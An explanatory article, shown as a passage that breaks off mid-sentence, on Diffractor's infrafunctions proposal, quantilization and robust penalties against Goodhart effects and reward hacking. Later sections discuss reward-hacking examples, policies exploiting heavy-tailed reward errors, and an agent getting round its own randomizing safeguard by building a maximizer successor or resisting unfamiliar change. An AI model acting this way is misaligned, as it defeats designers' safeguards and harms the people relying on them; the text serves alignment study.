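# Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization: Diffractor's proposal for milder optimization of flawed goals

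## What is an infrafunction, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An infrafunction represents an agent's goals when those goals may be partly wrong. Ordinary decision theory represents goals with a single utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. An infrafunction uses a set of utility functions instead, and the agent judges each course of action by the lowest score that any function in the set gives it. Such an agent can strictly prefer to choose at random, which an agent with one utility function never does.

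Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, set out the idea of infrafunctions in "Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization", a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to the *Infra-Bayesianism* tag page, an index of posts on the theory behind the idea, Appel published it on 27 April 2023. The proofs are in a companion post, *Infrafunctions Proofs*. Appel had sketched the idea a year earlier in a collection of miscellaneous results, but did little with it there. In the more ambitious 2023 post, Appel tries to show that an agent can randomize on principle and have no reason to change itself to stop.

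### Flawed goals and milder optimization

Suppose a designer wants an agent to pursue a true utility function V but can only supply a measure U that agrees with V on most options. Appel calls U a "corrupted" version of V. An agent that searches hard for the highest U will tend to choose the options where U most overstates V. The resulting loss of true value is a Goodhart effect.

In a made-up case with 100 plans, each plan from 1 to 99 is worth its own number, and U scores it correctly. Plan 100 is a disaster worth −100, but U gives it a score of 100. A maximizer of U always picks the disaster. Picking a plan at random leads to the disaster one time in a hundred, and the average true value is 48.5.

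Quantilization is a compromise between the two. It ranks the options by U and samples from the top fraction of a reference distribution ν, such as the distribution of what a human would do, instead of taking the single best option. If it samples from the top tenth, the agent draws from plans 91 to 100. It picks the disastrous plan one time in ten and gets an average true value of 75.5, better than either the maximizer or the human. Sampling from the top tenth never makes an option more than ten times as likely as it was under ν, so rare disasters stay fairly rare. How much that helps depends on how bad the disasters are. If plan 100 were worth −1,000, the quantilizer would average −14.5 and the human 39.5.

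### The objection to agents that randomize

A quantilizer acts at random, as does an agent that explores its surroundings or imitates the spread of human behaviour. The standard objection is that an agent clever enough to rewrite itself would stop randomizing. Appel formalizes this objection as Proposition 1. If the options form a compact metric space, such as a finite list or a closed interval of numbers, and U is bounded, then the probability distributions with the highest expected utility are exactly those that put all their probability on options that maximize U.

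If a distribution puts some probability on an inferior option, moving that probability to a better one raises the expected utility, so the distribution was not optimal. Conversely, a distribution confined to the best options has an expected utility equal to the maximum of U, which no distribution can exceed.

In the example of the 100 plans, the top tenth averages 95.5 as measured by U, while plan 100 scores 100. An agent that judges its own design by U therefore gains 4.5 by removing the other nine plans from its lottery, which also removes the safeguard. Since most utility functions have a single best option, the agent is pushed towards picking one option with certainty. Appel first states the strong conclusion that every alignment scheme relying on random behaviour must fail in a smart enough agent, then says the rest of the post will show that this is false.

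The proof is valid, so avoiding its conclusion means changing its premise that the agent maximizes expected utility under a single function. Expected utility under one function is linear in the probabilities. As the agent shifts from one distribution towards another, the score changes at a constant rate, so a mixture can never beat the better of the two. If the score curved and peaked somewhere in between, a mixture could beat both. But the agent needs a reason to score distributions this way other than its designers' wish that it randomize.

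### Sets of probability distributions

Appel finds the reason in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that hold sets of probability distributions and plan for the worst one. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed it with Appel. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over hypotheses, each of which is an exact probability distribution. Kosoy explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that the usual guarantees about learning assume one of these hypotheses is true, but the real world is too complicated for any of them to be. Kosoy's remedy, borrowed from an older field called imprecise probability, is to let a hypothesis be a closed convex set of distributions, meaning a set that contains its limits and every mixture of its members. A hypothesis can then specify one aspect of the world, for instance that every second bit in a sequence is zero, and leave the rest open.

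For an event that either happens or does not, such a set is an interval of probabilities, say from 0.3 to 0.45. The agent has Knightian uncertainty within the interval, meaning it assigns no probabilities to the values in it. It values a plan at the lowest expected value across the set, as if an adversary had picked the distribution. People in the field call this adversary Murphy, after Murphy's law.

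In the simplest case, an infradistribution is such a set, scored in this way. In the general definition, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives for finite settings, each distribution also has a scale factor and an offset. The offset records value from branches of the future that observation has since ruled out. The simple case is enough to show where infrafunctions come from.

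With the interval above, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens is worth 0.3, because Murphy picks the lowest probability. A ticket that pays 1 if the event does not happen is worth 0.55, because Murphy then picks the highest, 0.45. Half of each ticket pays 0.5 whatever happens, so it is worth 0.5, which is more than 0.425, the average of the two separate values. A rule that always values a mixture at no less than the average value of its parts is concave. Kosoy told Filan that one can also define infradistributions without mentioning sets, as concave rules that turn payoffs into values and never give a better payoff a lower value.

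### Swapping functions and distributions

An expected value is computed from a function f and a probability distribution μ, and is linear in each. The two have symmetrical roles in integration, because continuous functions on a space and finite signed measures on it (which include the probability distributions) are dual to one another. Appel swaps the roles of functions and distributions in the theory of infradistributions.

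| | Infradistribution | Infrafunction |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy picks from | a set of probability distributions | a set of utility functions |
| The agent scores | a function giving the payoffs of a plan | a probability distribution over options |
| The score is | the lowest expected value in the set | the lowest expected value in the set |

An infrafunction has two definitions. The first defines it as a closed convex set of utility functions, where a probability distribution over options gets the lowest expected value that any function in the set assigns to it. The second defines it as a concave function that takes a probability distribution over options and returns a number.

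The smallest example has two options, A and B, and two utility functions. V1 gives A the value 1 and B the value 0, while V2 gives A the value 0 and B the value 1. If the agent picks A for certain, Murphy picks V2 and the score is 0. If it picks B, Murphy picks V1 and the score is again 0. If the agent instead chooses A with probability p, its expected value is p under V1 and 1 − p under V2, and its score is the smaller of the two. That score rises from 0 to a peak of 1/2 at p = 1/2, then falls back to 0. The even mixture is strictly better than every other choice, and removing either option from it would lower the score to 0. The best odds need not be even. If V1 gave A the value 3, the expected values would be 3p and 1 − p, and the score would peak at 3/4 when p = 1/4.

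The worst-case rule is what gives the agent a reason to flip a coin; doubt about the goal would not be enough. A Bayesian agent that thought V1 and V2 equally likely would average them, find that every choice has expected value 1/2, and have no reason to randomize. If it gave V1 a probability of 51 per cent, it would always pick A. The coin also helps only because Murphy must choose the utility function before it lands, knowing the agent's probabilities but not the result. If Murphy could choose after seeing the coin, the score would be 0 whatever the agent did.

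Proposition 1 still applies to V1 and V2 individually, but not to the worse of the two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, including a well-known axiom called independence, must act as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. Independence implies that an agent indifferent between A and B is also indifferent between B and a coin flip over the two. The agent in the example violates independence. A reader who regards independence as a requirement of rationality will count that against infrafunctions and think the original objection still stands.

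### Theorem 1

Appel's main mathematical claim in this part of the post is that the two definitions are equivalent. By Theorem 1, which Appel calls the Fundamental Theorem of Infrafunctions, the concave, upper-semicontinuous scores on distributions over a compact metric space correspond one to one with the closed, convex, upper-complete sets of continuous functions on that space.

Upper semicontinuity means that if a sequence of distributions approaches μ and their scores approach some number, μ itself scores at least that number. This guarantees that a best distribution exists. The theorem also allows a score of minus infinity, which an agent can use to rule out some distributions entirely.

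The conditions on the sets make the match unique. A set is upper-complete if, whenever it contains a function, it also contains every continuous function that is at least as high everywhere. Adding those higher functions changes no score, because Murphy always picks the function that gives the lowest score. Adding mixtures or limits of functions already in the set doesn't change any score either. For example, the mixture of V1 and V2 that gives both options 1/2 never rates a distribution below the lower of the two originals. Many sets therefore produce the same scores, and the three conditions select the largest of them.

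One direction of the proof is routine, because each utility function gives a linear score and the lower envelope of linear scores is concave and upper semicontinuous. The other direction starts with a score F and the set of all continuous functions whose expected value under every distribution μ is at least F(μ). The lower envelope of this set is therefore at least F, and the proof must show that it never exceeds F.

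The region on and below the graph of F is convex because F is concave, and closed because F is upper semicontinuous. For any point slightly above the graph, over some distribution μ, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a flat surface, or hyperplane, that passes between the point and the region. This hyperplane is the graph of the expected value of a continuous utility function. The function belongs to the collection because its expected value is nowhere below F, and at μ that expected value is no higher than the chosen point. Since the point can be arbitrarily close to the graph, the envelope equals F.

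A second separation argument shows that converting a set to a score and back adds no members. If a function W lies outside the set, some signed measure gives W a lower value than it gives any function inside. Upper-completeness forces this measure to be nonnegative. If it were negative somewhere, we could add a tall enough spike there to a function in the set, and the result would stay in the set but have a lower value than W. Once the measure is rescaled to a probability distribution, W scores below the set's worst case under it, so the recovered set excludes W.

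The companion post only briefly covers a complication that arises where F is minus infinity. The separating surface there may be vertical, and a vertical surface is not the graph of any utility function. The usual repair is to take a constant function above F and add a large multiple of the function that defines the vertical surface. The sum can be made as low as needed at μ without going below F anywhere else, so the theorem still holds.

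Economists had reached much the same result shortly before. In *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (January 2023), Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine proved that a real-valued score over lotteries is the lower envelope of a family of expected utilities if and only if it is concave and upper semicontinuous. Appel adds the unique set for each score and uses the correspondence to describe what an agent wants. Corrao and colleagues also showed that Mark Machina in 1984 and Fabio Maccheroni in 2002 had made errors by assuming that some function in the family always attains the worst case.

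That fails for entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. With two options, A and B, entropy is 0 when either is chosen for certain and highest for the even mixture, and its graph is infinitely steep at both ends. Its set consists of the functions that give A the value −log q and B the value −log(1 − q), for each q strictly between 0 and 1, and every function above any of them. Choosing A for certain scores 0, but every function in the set gives A a value above 0. Murphy can bring that value as close to 0 as desired by moving q towards 1, but it never reaches 0, and the value of B grows without bound.

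The same example disproves Conjecture 1, which Appel left open, if the conjecture refers, as it presumably does, to the same correspondence as Theorem 1. The conjecture is that scores which are continuous, and not merely upper semicontinuous, correspond to sets whose minimal functions have compact closure. (A function is minimal if nothing else in the set lies below it.) Entropy is continuous and concave, and each function in the family just described is minimal. Since their values are unbounded, their closure cannot be compact. The companion post contains no proof of the conjecture, and none of its proofs relies on it. The *Infra-Bayesianism* tag page, whose entries run to December 2025, lists no later title about infrafunctions.

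## What uncertainty about a utility function makes quantilizing the best choice?

An agent does best to quantilize if it knows a limit on the average error in its utility function, but not where the errors lie. Appel writes this belief as ∫|U − V| dν ≤ ε, where U is the agent's utility function and V is the true one. This means that the average gap between U and V is at most ε when options are drawn from the reference distribution ν. The agent believes nothing else about V. It scores each policy, here a probability distribution μ over options, by its lowest expected value under any V that satisfies the inequality.

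If ν picks an option x with probability ν(x), the gap at x can be at most ε/ν(x). With ε = 1, U can overrate an option by at most 2 if humans choose it half the time, by at most 1,000 if they choose it one time in a thousand, and by any amount if they never choose it. A policy that gives any probability to an option that ν never picks therefore scores minus infinity.

Always choosing one option also exposes the agent to a large loss, even if that option is fairly common. Murphy does the most damage by putting the whole error on the option whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. The score is therefore μ(U) − ε · max μ(x)/ν(x), where μ(U) is the expected value of U. The agent has to spread its probability over many options to keep the largest factor low.

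In the earlier example of 100 plans, U overrates plan 100 by 200, so the average gap under uniform sampling is 2. An agent that knows only that ε = 2 does best to sample evenly from the top 20 plans, which guarantees an average of 80.5. It gets exactly that here, because plan 100's error is as large as the bound allows. Sampling from the top tenth gave 75.5. The best fraction to sample from depends on the error bound. If plan 100 were worth −1,000, the bound would have to be 11. The agent would then sample from the top 47 plans and average 53.6, while the top tenth would average −14.5.

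The agent needs some restriction on the errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues defined a policy's loss as how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. They proved that if any corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. To avoid this, they capped the number of corrupt states. Since their rewards lie between 0 and 1, a cap of 5 states in 100 means that the expected error in a uniformly sampled state is at most 0.05.

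A maximizer can cause a disaster even when its utility function has a low average error. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with four settings, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to humans, the last of which makes two trains collide. A maximizer that values the first three correctly but assigns 1.0 to the collision will cause it. The average error under uniform sampling is 0.25, and an agent using Appel's rule with that bound would sample from its top three settings. It would still cause the collision one time in three, and the average true value would be 0.53, compared with 0.5 for a random setting. Quantilizing can't do much about disasters if ν often produces them.

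### What Taylor and Kosoy had already proved

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilization in 2015. Taylor assumed that actions carry a hidden cost that U leaves out. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), an agent that samples from the top tenth of ν has at most 10 times the expected cost of ν itself. For the top hundredth, the limit is 100 times.

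Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same cost guarantee. A strategy with this guarantee can't make any action more than ten times as likely as ν does, because the whole cost might fall on that action. Within this limit, a strategy gets the most U by raising the best actions to ten times their probability under ν and dropping the rest, which is the same as sampling from the top tenth. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler approximation, drawing N actions from ν and taking the best, which never makes an action more than N times as likely.

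*When to use quantilization* credits Kosoy with the next step, that some fraction must give the highest guaranteed true value because each fraction gives the most U for its cost guarantee. Appel therefore credits the quantilization result to Taylor and Kosoy. Appel describes the generalization that connects quantilization with maximization as new.

Taylor's hidden cost can only make actions worse than they look, while Appel's errors can make them worse or better. This difference does not change the scores, since Murphy never makes an option better. But Appel's inequality needs its absolute value, because if the bound covered only the net error, huge hidden gains on some actions could offset huge hidden losses on others. *When to use quantilization* explains that only imitating ν would then keep any guarantee.

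MIRI also noted that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of ν and behave poorly in repeated games, though Kosoy later extended the method to sequential decisions.

### The Lp Ball Theorem

Appel's generalization changes how the agent measures the error. The Lp norm of a function f is ‖f‖_p = (∫|f|^p dν)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1. With p = 1 it is the average of |f| under ν, and a higher p gives more weight to large values of |f|. With p = ∞ it is the largest value of |f| among options that ν can produce. The agent now believes that ‖U − V‖_p ≤ ε, so V lies in a ball around U.

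By the Lp Ball Theorem, the worst-case score of a policy μ is

μ(U) − ε‖dμ/dν‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here dμ/dν is the factor by which μ changes the probability of each option, which is μ(x)/ν(x) when there are finitely many options. The best policy is proportional to ν · max(U − b, 0)^(p−1) for some threshold b.

The score follows from Hölder's inequality. Let e = U − V be the amount by which U overrates each option. The agent's expected true value is μ(U) minus the integral of e · dμ/dν under ν. The inequality bounds this integral by ‖e‖_p · ‖dμ/dν‖_q, which is at most ε‖dμ/dν‖_q. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, Murphy reaches this limit by making e proportional to (dμ/dν)^(q−1), which puts the largest errors where the agent has raised the probability most.

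*Infrafunctions Proofs* derives the best policy with a less formal argument. If moving a little probability from one option to another would raise the score, the policy is not the best. All the options the policy uses must therefore have the same marginal value, and solving for μ gives the formula. Appel says this part reaches only "a physics level of rigor".

For finite p, the missing step can be proved directly. Let g = max(U − b, 0), with the threshold b chosen so that ‖g‖_p = ε. Murphy can lower every option above b to exactly b, so no policy can guarantee more than b. The policy in the theorem guarantees b because its expected U exceeds b by ε^p / ∫g^(p−1) dν, and its penalty is the same amount.

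Here is a made-up example, which is not Appel's. Ten options have scores from 1 to 10, ν is uniform, and ε = 1.1.

| p | Best policy | Expected U | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The top five options, with probability 0.2 each | 8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | The top three options, with probabilities of about 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15 | 9.36 | 7.17 |
| ∞ | The top option | 10 | 8.9 |

With p = 1, the exponent p − 1 is zero, so every option above the threshold keeps its relative probability under ν, which is quantilization. The top five options exceed 5.8 by 0.2, 1.2, 2.2, 3.2 and 4.2. The excesses add up to 11, an average of 1.1 over all ten options, which is Murphy's budget. Always taking the top option would guarantee 10 − 1.1 × 10 = −1.

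The agent becomes more cautious as ε grows. It can take the top option every time if ε is at most 0.1. Once ε reaches 4.5, the gap between the average score of 5.5 and the lowest score of 1, it can do no better than imitate ν.

With p = 2, the probability of each option is proportional to how far its utility exceeds the threshold, so the agent favours the top option without relying on it alone. With p = ∞, no option can be wrong by more than ε, so randomizing has no benefit. The guarantees rise with p because the same ε represents a stronger belief, not because the agent has found a better policy.

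The belief for p = ∞ is often unrealistic. Everitt and colleagues rejected it because all their examples violated it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets, and got a high score while losing every race.

### Softmax and KL penalties

Appel left open what uncertainty would make an agent use softmax, which picks each option x with probability proportional to ν(x) · exp(βU(x)). A larger β favours high scores more strongly. Researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains agents by reward, had already answered this question.

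Softmax maximizes μ(U) − KL(μ‖ν)/β. The KL divergence is the average of log(μ(x)/ν(x)) under μ, and it measures how far μ has moved from ν. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends a 2014 analysis of single decisions by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee. It shows that the KL penalty amounts to assuming the worst V for which the average of exp(β(U − V)) under ν is at most 1. The set of all V that meet this condition is closed, convex and upper-complete, so it is the set that Theorem 1 assigns to the softmax agent's score.

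The belief is more optimistic than the quantilizer's. It implies that U does not overrate options on average under ν, and it limits how much U can overrate any option x to log(1/ν(x))/β, which grows slowly as options get rarer. If β = 1, U can overrate a one-in-a-million option by at most 13.8, while the quantilizer's belief with ε = 1.1 allows an error of 1.1 million. Softmax therefore puts more probability on highly rated options. In the ten-option example with β = 1, it gives the top option a probability of 0.63 and guarantees an expected utility of at least 8.16.

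Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a similar result for agents that get a bonus for entropy instead of a penalty for leaving ν. Brekelmans and colleagues object that Murphy can then only raise rewards, so the agent isn't protected against lower ones. For a finite list of options, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty for a uniform ν differ by a constant. The agent therefore behaves the same with either, but the bonus shifts every utility function in the set upwards by that constant.

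A KL penalty has to apply to the whole distribution over actions. *When to use quantilization* warns about agents that instead add to U a term for how common each action is, then take the action with the highest total. Such an agent still chooses a single action, and the loss from that action can be unlimited.

### When errors are heavy-tailed

Developers often use a KL penalty, with the original model as ν, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgments. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(β(U − V)) is then infinite for every β, so the true utility function lies outside the set of utility functions that the penalty protects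 against.

Suppose a policy gives probability c/t to outputs with a reward above a large number t. These outputs add about c to the expected reward. If the reward is heavy-tailed, such outputs are not very rare under the original model, so the policy's KL divergence from that model can shrink to zero as t grows. A policy can thus get an arbitrarily high expected reward with almost no KL penalty, while its true utility is no better than the original model's. If the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true utility, relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit.

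The quantilizer's guarantee requires only a finite average error, which many heavy-tailed distributions have. But a finite average doesn't make it safe to keep shrinking the fraction of options the quantilizer samples from. Kwa and colleagues also studied agents that sample only options with U above a threshold. When the errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails than it does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true utility of the sampled options back to the average under ν.

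They found the reward models they tested were mostly consistent with light tails. In 1 per cent of cases, one policy used the highest-reward text their search could find. Its KL divergence was about 13, but its reward rose by less than 0.03. They tested only one small and one medium-sized model, and a light-tailed reward is evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

### Chi-squared penalties

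With p = 2, Appel's penalty is ε√(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (dμ/dν)² under ν, minus 1. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derived a similar penalty against reward hacking, the RL term for Goodhart effects. They assume the agent's proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Their penalty is σ√(1 − r²) · √χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under that policy. It has no 1 added to χ² because correlation doesn't depend on the average of either reward. If Appel's errors had to average zero under ν, the p = 2 penalty would also lose the 1 and become ε√χ².

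In one experiment, an agent gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The true reward measured their health, while the proxy put more weight on the cost of insulin. The results below are median true rewards, in thousands, for each method at its best penalty strength.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Base policy, no training | −72.6 |
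| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Most of the improvement came from penalizing changes in the states the agent reaches as well as in its actions. Small changes in doses can add up to very different glucose levels. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less. In an RLHF experiment, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, but the KL results varied by 0.27 between runs.

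In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead solved for the worst reward with the given correlation. If the proxy R has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, each candidate for the true reward is, up to scale and a constant, r times R plus an error uncorrelated with R. Murphy controls only the error. The agent therefore maximizes r · μ(R) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − μ(R)²), which does not penalize it for moving towards higher proxy reward as such. Across five environments, this method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected, since it optimizes the worst case directly.

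### The Crappy Optimizer Theorem

Appel's post also approaches mild optimization from the other direction, starting with an optimizer and asking what it implicitly maximizes. An optimizer s takes a function f and returns an option s(f), which earns the score f(s(f)). The Crappy Optimizer Theorem places four conditions on these scores:

- Adding a constant to f adds the same constant to the score.
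- Multiplying f by a nonnegative number multiplies the score by that number.
- The score for f + g is at most the score for f plus the score for g.
- If f is never positive, the score is not positive either.

All four hold if and only if there is a closed convex set of probability distributions such that the score for every f is the highest expected value of f in the set. A weak optimizer of this kind therefore scores exactly the same as a perfect optimizer that can choose only distributions in that set.

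The theorem is most useful if s may return a probability distribution, scored by its expected value. A quantilizer with a fixed fraction then meets all four conditions. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth scores the same as a maximizer restricted to distributions that make no option more than ten times as likely as ν does. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the fraction.

Appel warns against reading too much into the theorem and advises readers to work out how their favourite optimizer violates its conditions. Softmax violates the scaling condition because doubling f makes it favour the best options more strongly. An agent that quantilizes with a fixed ε also violates it. In the ten-option example, doubling every score while keeping ε = 1.1 makes the agent switch from the top five options to the top three, so its expected score rises from 8 to 18 instead of doubling to 16. Gradient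 ascent, which climbs uphill from a starting point, can violate the condition on sums, because adding g may fill a dip that would have stopped the search on f.

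## Would the agent keep its mild goal, and could it know its error bound?

Appel proved that an agent with an infrafunction has no reason to swap it for another goal after a new observation, provided the agent updates the infrafunction in a certain way. The proof takes the infrafunction as given, including the error bound in the case of a quantilizer. It is much less clear how anyone could find a bound that is both true and small enough to be useful.

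### Updating an infrafunction

Unlike an agent with one utility function, an agent with a set of them can't ignore events that did not happen. It tries to raise the lowest expected value in the set, and the higher a function scores in other branches of the future, the less the agent needs to raise its score in this one.

In Appel's Definition 1, the agent has seen a history h, meaning its actions and observations so far. The environment e gives the probability of each observation, and π¬h is the agent's policy everywhere except after h. The agent takes each utility function f in its set and does three things:

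1. It restricts f to the futures that follow h.
2. It multiplies the result by P(h), the probability that h happens.
3. It adds a constant, which is the value f gets from the branches where h does not happen, weighted by their probabilities.

The updated function is P(h) · f↓h + E[1¬h · f], where f↓h is the restricted function and 1¬h equals 1 in the branches without h and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores each option by the lowest value that any of the updated functions assigns to it.

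The two-option example from the first section shows the effect, though the coin and arithmetic are not Appel's. V1 gives A the value 1 and B the value 0, and V2 does the reverse. The agent plans to toss a fair coin, then do A on heads and B on tails, which guarantees 1/2. The coin lands heads. On tails the agent would have done B, which adds nothing to V1 and 1/2 to V2. If it now does A with probability x, the updated scores are x/2 for V1 and (1 − x)/2 + 1/2 = 1 − x/2 for V2. The V1 score is never higher than the V2 score, so the worst case is x/2, which is largest at x = 1. The agent therefore does A, as planned, and keeps its guarantee of 1/2.

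An agent that ignored the tails branch would compare x with 1 − x and want to toss again. If it still did B on tails, its overall chance of doing A would fall to 1/4, and so would its guarantee. If it tossed again on tails too, the guarantee would return to 1/2. But it would have the same reason to toss again after every toss, so it might never act.

After heads, the updated V2 is at least as high as the updated V1 for both options, so Murphy can always pick V1. The agent now behaves exactly like a maximizer of V1. The coin has already supplied the randomness in its overall plan.

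A quantilizer also carries out the plan it draws, even if another plan scores higher on U. In the example of the 100 plans with ε = 2, the agent samples from the top 20 plans and guarantees 80.5. Suppose it draws plan 81, the lowest of the 20. Switching to plan 100 whenever it drew plan 81 would raise its expected U by 0.95, but would make plan 100 ten times as likely as under ν, instead of five times. The penalty would rise from 10 to 20, and the guarantee would fall to 71.45, so the agent carries out plan 81.

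### What Theorem 3 proves

Theorem 3, which Appel calls Dynamic Consistency, covers any environment e, history h, off-history policy π¬h and pair of infrafunctions F and G:

F((π¬h • π_F) · e) ≥ F((π¬h • π_G) · e)

Here π_F is the best continuation after h according to the updated F, and π_G is the best according to G. The symbol • joins a continuation to the rest of the policy, and multiplying by e gives the probabilities of the resulting histories. At the start, the agent expects to do at least as well by updating F as by later adopting any other goal. G can be an ordinary utility function, so the theorem covers switching to plain maximization.

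The proof of this result in *Infrafunctions Proofs* does little more than expand the definition and regroup the expectations. Multiplying by P(h) and adding the constant make each updated function's expected value equal to that of the original function under the whole policy. The lowest values are therefore equal too, and the same continuation maximizes both. An agent can thus update an infrafunction consistently, but it must know what it would have done in branches that never happened. Appel calls this dependence undesirable and notes that consistent updating of infradistributions has the same drawback.

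The theorem also assumes a single environment, though this can be a probability-weighted mixture of environments. It doesn't cover an agent with Knightian uncertainty about its environment, which is the main subject of infra-Bayesianism. After a history with P(h) = 0, every updated function is a constant, so all continuations score the same and the theorem doesn't help choose between them.

Another restriction is that the environment reacts to what the agent does, not to how it decides. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor rewards agents that it expects to make a certain choice, so an agent can gain by changing how it decides before the prediction. One reader of Appel's post suggested that an agent using causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause, might be reflectively stable. Another replied that such an agent would rewrite itself if it expected to face Newcomb's problem,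 and the first agreed.

Appel describes dynamic consistency as necessary for stability. A dynamically consistent agent's observations give it no reason to change its goal, but it might still build another agent that lacks its caution.

### Would it build a maximizer?

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, raised this problem before Appel's post appeared. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen warned that a quantilizer might build a maximizer as its successor, and suggested penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected. A commenter replied that quantilizers can be reflectively stable and pointed to Appel's forthcoming work.

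The danger is greatest for agents that do long and difficult work. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* (2024) says that most alignment work does not aim for goals that survive an AI's reflection on its values. The paper describes this approach as sensible, but warns that "stepping back", an ability that long projects require, could undermine it. Gillen has argued that difficult work involves frequent failure, and that failure leads an agent to reconsider its approach at a high level.

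The main objection in the comments on Appel's post is that the error bound hides most of the difficulty. The commenter who raised it defined reflective stability as almost never following a plan that gets around the agent's own safeguard, for instance by building an optimizer that doesn't randomize. An ordinary quantilizer already has this property if its bound is true. The bound implies that plans to build an optimizer that scores well on U but badly on the true utility function are rare under ν, and the quantilizer can raise their probability only by a limited factor.

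By this argument, the damage is limited but still possible. If plan 100 involved building a maximizer, an agent sampling from the top 20 plans would still choose it one time in 20. The infrafunction explains why Appel's agent randomizes, but the agent follows the same policy as the quantilizer, so it is no safer or more stable.

The commenter added that the agent can choose one action at a time, as long as it samples each action from the distribution over whole plans, given the actions so far. Another reader wondered whether quantilizing each step separately would be equivalent, but left the question open. The methods differ because quantilizing each step can increase a plan's probability much more. Suppose a plan has two steps with ten equally likely actions each, and U is the sum of the ratings for each step. The top tenth of whole plans contains ten plans, each ten times as likely as before.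 Taking the top tenth at each step leaves a single plan, which is 100 times as likely as before.

It is harder to find a ν for which a small bound is true. A simple distribution over plans does not separate those that build optimizers from the rest, so the commenter expects optimizer-building plans to dominate the highest scores. If one plan in 1,000 builds an optimizer and all of these plans score higher under U than the others, a quantilizer that samples from the top thousandth will always build one. Sampling from the top tenth reduces this to one time in 100, but makes the optimization much weaker.

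One reply was to use human behaviour, seen through a particular user interface, as ν. People can't rewrite themselves to stop quantilizing, so ν would not include that action. But people can build successors. The reader imagined a ν in which they are equally likely to build a quantilizer or a plain optimizer, and saw no reason why the agent would prefer the quantilizer.

The 100 plans can settle this case. Suppose the agent must hand over its choice to one of two successors. The first maximizes U and so picks the disastrous plan 100, while the second samples from the top 20 plans. The agent's decision depends on what it applies its bound to:

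| What the agent scores | Bound | Maximizer guarantees | Quantilizer guarantees | What it builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan that results | 2 | −100 | 80.5 | The quantilizer |
| The choice of successor | 2 (false) | 96 | 86.5 | The maximizer |
| The choice of successor | 105 (true) | −110 | −119.5 | Either, with equal probability |

In the second row, both successors are common under ν, so the agent believes that U overrates each by at most 4. But U actually overrates the maximizer by 200 and the quantilizer by 10, an average of 105. With a bound of 105, the agent can do no better than imitate ν. It then builds the maximizer half the time, and its average true value is −9.75.

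The first row shows how an infrafunction could help, and the commenter made a similar suggestion. If an infrafunction scores consequences and treats a successor's actions like the agent's own, the agent can work out that building a maximizer is a bad idea, and it will prefer successors that randomize for the same reason that it randomizes itself. An infrafunction that scores only the agent's policies saves no computation, because proving the bound would already have required working out the consequences of most policies.

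### Boundaries around familiar situations

The commenter also suggested drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and plans, outside which Murphy could choose much lower utilities. Simple boundaries would be harder for the agent to exploit, and designers might teach them from relatively few, mostly familiar examples or from abstract descriptions. An infrafunction can include many such boundaries and can allow stronger optimization in some regions than in others.

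The boundaries have to limit the total damage Murphy can do. If they only set a lowest possible utility for each outcome, Murphy will choose the lowest value for every outcome. The infrafunction then amounts to a single pessimistic utility function, and by Proposition 1 the agent has no reason to randomize. The error bound avoids this because the more Murphy damages one option, the less it can damage others.

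Scoring consequences has another drawback, which the commenter thought unavoidable. If the agent gets a low score whenever the world becomes unfamiliar, it has a reason to stop people from making the world unfamiliar, for example by introducing a radically new technology. An infrafunction over policies does not create this incentive in the same way, but it also doesn't account for what successors do. An agent that must take responsibility for its successors' effects on the world will tend to take responsibility for people's effects too.

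### Where a bound could come from

Gillen proposed using a generalization bound from machine learning, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. The simplest way to get one is to test the model on labelled examples left out of its training data, then add a margin for sampling error.

In Gillen's proposal, the model learns from labelled examples to predict the true utility V(π) of any policy π, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its prediction is a probability density φ over possible values. A model of human behaviour, γ, plays the part of ν. The bound is

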